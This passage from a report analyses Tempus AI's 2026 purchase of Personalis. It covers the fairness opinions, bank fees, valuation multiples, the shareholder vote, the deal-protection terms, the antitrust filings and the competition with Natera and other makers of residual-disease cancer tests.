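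A high discount rate seems more realistic for a company that lost money on its tests and depended on future insurance decisions. Tempus can finance Personalis more easily than Personalis could alone, but that doesn't make doctors or insurers more likely to accept the test. Each bank's rate also made it easier for the bank to give the opinion its client needed, since a low valuation makes a price look fair to the seller and a high one makes it look fair to the buyer. This is a reason to treat all three opinions cautiously, though it isn't evidence of bad faith.

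The banks also earned most of their money only if the deal closed:

| Bank | Client | Total fee | Part that depended on closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centerview | Personalis | about $29.4 million | $28.4 million |
| TD Cowen | Personalis | about $15 million | about $14 million |
| Morgan Stanley | Tempus | $15 million | $12 million |

Such fees are common in takeovers, and they give a bank a reason to favor a deal over no deal. Centerview had done no work for either company in the previous two years, while TD Cowen had worked for both. TD Cowen helped sell Tempus's shares to the public and earned less than $5 million from Tempus over two years. Morgan Stanley earned between $25 million and $45 million from Tempus over the same period. Personalis's board knew about TD Cowen's ties, and hiring a second bank without such ties was a sensible precaution.

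### Seventeen times revenue

Personalis's revenue of $22.4 million in the second quarter of 2026 comes to about $90 million a year. The announced price of $1.5 billion is about 17 times that. Multiples for the same deal vary because people use different prices and different years:

| Price | Revenue | Multiple |
|---|---|---|
| $1.5 billion | $90 million, second-quarter rate | 17 |
| $1.7 billion | $90 million, second-quarter rate | 19 |
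| $1.7 billion | $65 million, the 12 months to June 2026 | 26 |
| $1.7 billion | $172 million, Tempus's forecast for 2028 | 10 |

InsideArbitrage's *Tempus AI To Acquire Personalis for $1.5 Billion* (2026) gives a multiple of 22.29, which is probably the $1.5 billion price divided by Personalis's sales over the past year.

The $1.7 billion price was 26 times Personalis's revenue for the past year, more than twice the median of 12 in Morgan Stanley's list of past takeovers. Investors valued Tempus at only 6.57 times its expected 2026 revenue. The price seems more ordinary when compared with expected 2028 revenue, on which similar companies had a median multiple of 9.4, but Personalis would have to more than double its revenue by then.

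Tempus was also buying data it already had the right to use. Its sales agreement with Personalis paid Tempus a fee for each test it sold and let it use the genetic data from both first and repeat tests. If Tempus licensed that data to others, it owed Personalis between 10% and 20% of the revenue, though by August 2026 there had been no such revenue. The purchase ended that obligation.

### The fall in Tempus's shares

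Tempus's shares were down 8.06%, or about $4.20, at $48.24 around midday on July 20, Webull reported. The ownership percentages in the merger filing imply that Tempus had roughly 185 million Class A shares, so the fall cut the company's market value by nearly $800 million, about half the announced price for Personalis.

The large fall in Tempus's share price suggests that many investors doubted the deal was worth its price, but it doesn't reliably measure any overpayment. When a buyer pays in stock, traders often sell its shares short while buying the target's, so that they profit only from the gap between the two. Existing shareholders also faced owning a smaller part of the company.

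Before the announcement, stock analysts' predictions of Personalis's share price a year later ranged from $10 to $18, with a median of $13. Tempus paid 25% more than that median.

In the announcement, Tempus's chief executive, Eric Lefkofsky, defended the deal by pointing to doctors' growing use of the test and insurers' growing coverage of it.

By November, Tempus's average share price was about $66.46, roughly 27% above its level before the announcement. Tempus had other good news in those months, so the recovery doesn't prove that investors had changed their minds about Personalis.

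### When a shareholder is the buyer

Tempus owned about 12% of Personalis and sold most of its tests, so it knew a lot about demand for them that other investors didn't. It also had an interest in paying the other shareholders as little as possible. The companies treated the merger as subject to Rule 13e-3, a US rule for deals in which a company, or a party closely connected to it, buys out its public shareholders and takes it off the stock market.

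The rule requires the buyer to explain its reasons for the deal and state whether it thinks the deal is fair to unconnected shareholders. It also required the companies to file the 12 sets of preliminary material that the banks gave Personalis's board between February and July. The rule doesn't set a minimum price or let regulators reject a low one.

Tempus wrote that the merger was fair to the other shareholders, but also that it had not analyzed that itself or hired anyone to do so. It adopted the board's reasons, so its statement adds almost nothing to the board's.

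Personalis's board could have required a separate majority vote of shareholders unconnected with Tempus, or appointed an independent negotiator to act only for them. It considered both unnecessary, partly because every outside director had approved the deal after long negotiations. That was reasonable, since Tempus had no seat on the board and couldn't outvote the other shareholders. But a separate vote would have taken little effort and directly addressed the objection.

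### Terms that discouraged other bidders

After signing, Personalis couldn't look for other buyers. It could talk to one that came forward with a proposal likely to be better, but several terms made such a proposal difficult:

- Tempus had the right to match a better offer before the board could change its recommendation.
- The board could withdraw its support for the merger, but it couldn't end the agreement to accept a better offer. It still had to hold the vote.
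- Merck had to vote for the merger even then, and Tempus was voting its own shares in favor.
- Personalis would have owed Tempus $76.8 million if the board had withdrawn its support and Tempus had then ended the agreement, or in some cases if Personalis had made another deal soon after this one failed.

The fee comes to about 65 cents a share, which would have made a rival bid more expensive but would hardly have prevented one. The duty to hold the vote was probably the bigger obstacle, because a rival would have had to spend months persuading shareholders to reject the Tempus deal, with about a quarter of the shares already committed to it. The board acknowledged that those committed shares might deter other bidders, although it thought the fee by itself would not.

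The board's main defense was that it had obtained the best price available. It believed Tempus would leave if pushed further, and it had already judged the competitor's $17 too uncertain to accept.

This is a fairly strong defense, because restrictions after signing do less harm when bidders have competed beforehand. But the search was narrow. Apart from companies that already had contracts with Personalis or had approached it first, the board invited only one company to bid. It discussed contacting more but decided that none was likely to match Tempus. If that judgment was wrong, the agreement gave a new bidder little chance to make a better offer.

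### What executives and directors gained

Chris Hall, Personalis's chief executive, held shares, options and other stock awards worth $32.3 million at the deal price. The other three executives each had holdings worth $10.0 million to $18.4 million, and the six outside directors each had $2.8 million to $3.4 million. Most of the value came from options they already had.

These holdings gave them good reason to want a high price. Hall's two million options had an average exercise price of roughly $4, so they were worth about $3 million when the shares traded at $5.50 in April and $24.7 million at $16.25. But a large, certain gain can also make a director or executive too willing to accept an offer rather than risk staying independent.

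Hall was also due about $1.3 million in cash if he lost his job within a year of the merger. His unvested awards, worth $11.4 million at the filing's share price of $12.38, would vest as well. The $11.4 million overlaps with the $32.3 million, so the two shouldn't be added.

Tempus also agreed to a pool of up to $10 million in stock to encourage employees to stay. Most awards would vest over two years, but any award to Hall would vest in full at closing, so it would give him no reason to stay afterward. Personalis had granted nothing from the pool by the end of August.

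Shareholders had a separate, nonbinding vote on the executives' payments. They approved them by 81,995,428 votes to 4,962,692, according to secwatch.observer.

### The vote without Tempus and Merck

On November 30, shareholders cast 79,309,965 votes for the merger and 7,872,154 against, and holders of 1,002,761 shares abstained. Tempus and Merck together held about 27 million shares, all committed to a yes vote.

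Excluding the two companies' shares, about 52 million votes favored the merger, out of roughly 81 million shares that other investors owned. That is about 64% of those investors' shares and 85% of the ones they voted. The estimate assumes that neither company's stake had changed since the summer. Even if they had changed somewhat, the merger would very probably have won the separate majority vote that the board chose not to require.

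This is good evidence that shareholders preferred the deal to none, but they had no chance to vote on the competitor's $17. Some were traders who had bought after the announcement. Google listed Personalis at $14.02 in August, and someone who bought at that price stood to gain 16% from the merger even if $16.25 was a bad price for long-term investors.

### Appraisal claims and litigation

Shareholders who thought the price too low could use their appraisal rights, which let them ask a Delaware court to decide the fair value of their shares instead of accepting what Tempus paid. To qualify, they had to demand an appraisal before the vote and not vote for the merger. Delaware law gives them 120 days after closing, until the end of March 2027, to file a petition.

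An appraisal is risky because the court can award less than the deal price. Delaware judges leave out any value that the merger creates, and they often rely heavily on the deal price when bidders have competed. Most of the valuations by Centerview and TD Cowen would support Tempus in an appraisal. A shareholder's best evidence would probably be the cash flow analysis in which Morgan Stanley, Tempus's own adviser, valued Personalis at $17.00 or more.

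Former Personalis shareholders who kept their Tempus stock will also bear part of the cost if Tempus has to pay damages in an older dispute that is not about the merger. In May 2025, the investment firm Spruce Point Capital published a report alleging that Tempus had overstated its AI capabilities, and Tempus's shares fell 19.2% in a day. A class action described by Glancy Law accuses Tempus of misleading its investors before that fall.

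## What does the deal change for rival tests and competition?

The deal changes the market for residual-disease tests less than its price might suggest, because Tempus was already selling most of Personalis's tests. Natera, the market leader, sells about 30 times as many. The purchase stops rivals from buying Personalis and leaves Tempus with little reason to develop its own tumor-informed test, but neither effect matters much to competition while Natera is so far ahead. The companies were free to close the deal under US antitrust law on December 1, after Tempus had given officials extra time to review it.

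### Natera's lead

Natera processed about 316,000 residual-disease tests for doctors in the third quarter of 2026, according to Hupp (2026), *What Natera (NTRA) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*. That was roughly 113,000 more than a year earlier, and the increase was about 11 times Personalis's entire volume in the second quarter.

| | Natera, third quarter of 2026 | Personalis, second quarter of 2026 |
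|---|---|---|
| Clinical tests | about 316,000 | 10,384 |
| Tests included in the count | Signatera and Latitude | NeXT Personal and NeXT Dx |
| Growth in a year | 56% | 199% |
| Average revenue per test | about $1,290 (Signatera) | about $245 |
| Company gross margin | about 65% | 21% |
| Claimed detection limit | about 100 ppm (standard Signatera) | 1.67 ppm |
| Medicare coverage | Colorectal, breast, ovarian, bladder and early liver cancer, among others; response to immunotherapy | Breast and lung cancer; response to immunotherapy |

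Natera's margin also includes its prenatal tests and other products. Personalis's total revenue rose to $25.6 million in the third quarter (Lincoln, 2026, *Personalis (NASDAQ:PSNL) Announces Quarterly Earnings Results*).

Natera's advantage in payment may be harder to match than its advantage in volume. At $1,290 each, Personalis's second-quarter tests would have brought in about $13.4 million, more than five times their actual revenue. Natera is still adding to its Medicare coverage. It won the liver cancer decision after about a year of work with MolDX, the program that reviews such tests, and has nine or ten more applications under way.

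Even so, Natera generated cash but still lost money in the third quarter, partly because it spends heavily on clinical trials and on developing tests for early cancer detection. But its results suggest that Tempus could win broad coverage, sell far more tests and still wait years for a profit.

Doctors use residual-disease tests for fewer than 10% of the patients who could have them in most cancers, according to MedCity News' *Tempus AI Strikes $1.5B Deal to Buy Personalis*. Several companies therefore have room to grow, and Tempus can sell many more tests without taking customers from Natera.

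### The other tests

Several other companies sell residual-disease tests, and two of the largest laboratory and medical companies in the US now own one.

| Test | Owner | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Oncodetect | Abbott, through Exact Sciences | Tumor-informed, up to about 200 mutations |
| Haystack MRD | Quest Diagnostics | Tumor-informed, up to about 50 mutations |
| RaDaR ST | NeoGenomics | Tumor-informed, up to about 48 mutations |
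| Reveal | Guardant Health | Tumor-naive |
| Latitude | Natera | Tumor-naive |
| xM | Tempus | Tumor-naive |

Personalis's test, NeXT Personal, was behind several rival tests in colorectal cancer. Medicare covers Signatera, Reveal, Oncodetect and RaDaR ST for some patients with the disease, but by August 2026 it had not agreed to cover NeXT Personal for them. The gap matters because colorectal and breast cancer are the two biggest uses of Natera's tests.

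Abbott completed its $21 billion purchase of Exact Sciences in March 2026, MedTech Dive reported. Exact's main product is Cologuard, a stool test that screens for colon cancer, so the price is a poor guide to the value of a residual-disease test. Quest bought Haystack in 2023, and Natera bought Foresight Diagnostics, the developer of another very sensitive test, in late 2025.

In most of these deals, a company that already reached many doctors bought a test it could sell to them. An independent Personalis would have had to compete with those companies while paying for its own sales force.

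### Why the detection limits don't line up

A company can accurately report its test's detection limit in several ways. Personalis advertises a 1.67 ppm threshold for NeXT Personal, not the 3.45 ppm that the test detects 95% of the time. If a rival advertised 3 ppm using the 95% standard, its test would look less sensitive than NeXT Personal even though it might be slightly more sensitive.

Laboratories also differ in what they count. Suppose 10 of every million genome copies in a blood sample come from the tumor. Cells normally carry two copies of each chromosome, and a tumor mutation is often on only one of them. If so, about five in every million DNA molecules at that position carry the mutation. One laboratory could report the fraction of DNA from the tumor, 10 ppm, and another could report the fraction with the mutation, 5 ppm.

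A test's detection limit also depends on how much DNA the laboratory uses. A laboratory that measures its limit with 30 nanograms of DNA has three times as many molecules to search as one that uses 10 nanograms. Many patients' blood samples won't contain 30 nanograms, so the test will be less sensitive for them than advertised.

Tumor-naive tests are harder still to compare, because many of them look for patterns of methylation and don't count a patient's own mutations.

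These differences are too small to explain the gap between 100 ppm and 1.67 ppm, but that gap applies only to the standard version of Signatera. Natera also offers a whole-genome version, for which it claims a limit of about 1 ppm, so Tempus can't rely on sensitivity alone to persuade doctors.

### What Tempus gained

Tempus no longer depends on a supplier that a competitor could buy. Lefkofsky told investors that Tempus had considered buying Personalis in 2023 but chose a sales agreement because the test needed several more years of investment. By 2026, relying on that agreement had become riskier because a competitor was bidding for Personalis.

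A rival that owned Personalis could have refused to renew the sales agreement in late 2028, leaving Tempus unable to sell a test it had spent five years teaching doctors to order. Tempus had negotiated some protection against a sale to a competitor, but a contract with an unwilling supplier would have been worth less to it than owning the laboratory.

Common ownership also removes a conflict over which tests to sell. Tempus used to earn its usual fee on a test even if no insurer would pay for it, while Personalis took the loss. Tempus now bears that loss, so it has a stronger reason to send its salespeople to doctors whose patients have coverage for the test.

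### What Personalis gained

The deal gave Personalis more secure access to Tempus's sales force, which it was already using. Personalis reported that more than 1,400 doctors ordered NeXT Personal in the second quarter. Tempus says it is connected to more than half of US cancer doctors, so its sales force has many more doctors to approach.

Tempus could have put more of its salespeople on the test under the old agreement, though. In its second-quarter results, Tempus (2026) quoted Lefkofsky as saying the partnership had "already demonstrated the strength" of combining the test with Tempus's sales operation, which suggests much of the benefit didn't require a merger.

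The stronger argument for owning Personalis is that Tempus can combine the residual-disease test with the tests it sells for choosing treatment. When the woman with lung cancer has her operation, the hospital could send Tempus one piece of tumor for both a treatment profile and a residual-disease panel. Her doctor would deal with one company, and the laboratory would use less tissue if it could prepare both tests from the same sample. Tempus would still need to sequence the whole genome for the panel, because its main profile doesn't cover it.

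This convenience could make it harder for a rival to compete, even with a better test. A doctor who already orders Tempus's profile may add NeXT Personal without comparing it with Signatera. Tissue could also be a problem, because a needle biopsy may provide enough tumor for only one laboratory, although a surgeon usually removes enough for several. Hospitals can limit this problem by keeping some tissue back and letting doctors order each test separately.

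### What other customers lost

Personalis supplied some of its own competitors. In the merger filing, Tempus said Personalis provided exome sequencing for other diagnostics companies. Natera was one of its customers.

Personalis had lost most of its business supplying other laboratories before the deal. Its revenue fell 44% to $14.5 million in the third quarter of 2025, partly because Natera was buying less, according to TipRanks' *Personalis Reports Q3 2025 Financial Results* (2025). In the first quarter of 2026, revenue was $15.5 million, down about 25% from a year earlier. Personalis described this as a planned decline in work outside its main business. Other laboratories therefore lost a supplier that was already shifting from serving them to selling its own test.

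Drug companies have more at stake. They and a few other customers provided $16.8 million, or 75%, of Personalis's revenue in the second quarter of 2026. A drug company that wanted an independent laboratory now has to send its trial samples to a business that also sells data and AI models to its competitors. Its contract may prevent Tempus from using the results elsewhere, but some customers may still prefer a laboratory that doesn't sell data or models. Others may like buying sequencing, residual-disease tests and patient data together.

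Merck, Personalis's largest customer, supported the merger. This is weak evidence that drug companies in general welcomed it, because Merck also owned about 13% of Personalis and made a large profit on its shares.

The most serious competition objection to the merger is that Tempus is now unlikely to build its own tumor-informed test. It had the laboratories, money and customers to develop one, especially once its agreement with Personalis ended. The merger also makes it unlikely that Personalis will hire a sales force and compete with Tempus, as it might otherwise have done.

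However, either project would have taken years, and doctors can still choose among tests from at least five other companies. Medicare's role in setting payment rates also limits how far Tempus could raise prices. If the merger does harm competition, it will more likely reduce the pressure on Tempus to improve its tests than raise prices, but competition from Natera should still give Tempus plenty of reason to improve them.

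### The antitrust reviews

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| July 31 | Tempus and Lefkofsky each filed US premerger forms |
| August 3 | Personalis sent a briefing paper to the UK's Competition and Markets Authority |
| August 13 | The UK authority confirmed that it had no further questions at that stage |
| August 31 | Date set for Tempus to withdraw its US form |
| September 2 | Date Tempus expected to refile |
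| December 1 | The companies completed the merger |

Personalis has a British subsidiary, and it submitted the UK paper voluntarily. Companies use such papers to find out whether the authority wants to investigate. The reply was not a formal approval, so the authority can generally still open a case within four months of a deal's completion, though it rarely has reason to after such a reply.

Under the US Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large merger must report it to both the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission and then wait before closing, according to class notes on merger law by Collins (2026). The wait is usually 30 days. Before it ends, the agency reviewing the deal must decide whether to make a "second request", a demand for many more documents. This extends the wait until the companies have complied, which can take months.

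Withdrawing and refiling gives the agency another 30 days to decide, a delay the buyer accepts in the hope of avoiding a much longer one. The buyer can do this once without paying a second filing fee if it refiles within two business days. Milbank (2025), a law firm, gives the example of a company that files on October 27. The first wait ends on November 26, and the company refiles by November 28 to start a new one.

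Tempus's dates fit this pattern. Thirty days from July 31 was Sunday, August 30, so the deadline moved to Monday, August 31. Tempus withdrew its antitrust filing that day, which gave the agency almost the whole first period to review the deal. Tempus gave no reason in the merger filing, and MLex's *Tempus AI pulling, refiling US antitrust paperwork for Personalis buyout* (2026) doesn't report one. Most likely, officials still had questions and Tempus thought it could answer them within another month.

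It is unclear exactly when and how the deal received US clearance, but the simplest explanation is that the second waiting period ran out in early October without a second request. If Tempus refiled on September 2, that period would have ended on October 2. The merger agreement required it to end before closing, so it must have ended by December 1. A second request would probably have delayed the deal into 2027. The companies also closed the day after Personalis's shareholders voted, which suggests that the vote was the last major step.

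Personalis's share price only partly fits this explanation. Two executives' shares sold for an average of $16.22 on September 18, three cents below the deal price, so investors seemed to expect approval. But Lincoln reported that the shares traded at $15.63 on November 6, about 4% below the deal price. Some investors may still have seen a risk that the deal would fail or be delayed.

The end of the waiting period doesn't mean that US officials found the merger harmless. They can challenge a merger after it closes, although they rarely do.

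Tempus and Personalis had little direct overlap that might concern officials. Tempus's own residual-disease test, xM, accounted for about 3% of the residual-disease tests Tempus sold in the first quarter of 2026, or around 200. Personalis's NeXT Dx competed with Tempus's tumor profiles, but Personalis's clinical tests of all kinds totaled only about 4% of the number Tempus ran.

This may explain why Personalis accepted weak protection against an antitrust failure. Tempus would have owed it $76.8 million only if an antitrust problem had stopped the merger mainly because Tempus broke its promises on seeking approval. The rival bidder, whose deal looked much more likely to run into antitrust trouble, had offered to pay $200 million if regulators blocked that deal. The Tempus agreement also allowed plenty of time, with a deadline of April 20, 2027 that could move as late as April 20, 2028 if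 only regulatory approval was missing.

### Patents

A patent dispute could hurt NeXT Personal more than a rival's sales force could. In December 2023, a US court ordered NeoGenomics to stop offering an earlier version of RaDaR to most new patients, because Natera was likely to show that the test infringed a patent. An appeals court upheld the order in 2024. NeoGenomics had to return to the market with a different version, RaDaR ST.

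That order didn't apply to NeXT Personal. Tracking 1,800 mutations instead of a few dozen may avoid some patents, but not any that cover earlier steps, such as how the laboratory copies the DNA or marks each molecule.

Personalis brought more than 70 patents to Tempus. A company can use patents to sue a rival or to bargain with one that threatens to sue. In 2024, Personalis and Myriad Genetics agreed, without a court's involvement, to license residual-disease patents to each other.

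Tempus can afford a long lawsuit more easily than Personalis could, but it also has more to lose if a court stops sales. Natera remains a well-funded opponent. It raised the upper end of its 2026 forecast for sales and administrative spending from $1.225 billion to $1.3 billion, partly because of legal costs.

### Will both kinds of test last?

In July, Lefkofsky said he expected both tumor-informed and tumor-naive tests to do well in the longer term, MedCity News reported. He has a commercial reason to say this, since Tempus now owns one of each. But Natera also sells both kinds, which suggests he isn't alone in seeing a use for tumor-naive tests.

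The best argument for his view is that some patients can't have a tumor-informed test. In PREDICT-DNA, the American breast cancer study, about 15% of the patients with tumor tissue didn't get a panel. For patients like them, a tumor-naive test may be the only option. It may also suit a patient who has to decide about chemotherapy before a laboratory can build her panel.

That is a smaller role than Tempus might want for xM. Doctors ordered it only about 200 times in a quarter, and in the Japanese colorectal study it missed 39% of relapsing patients four weeks after surgery. Faster panel-building would take away some of its remaining advantage. A tumor-naive test as accurate as NeXT Personal would be a much bigger change, because no patient would need the weeks of sequencing and panel-building.
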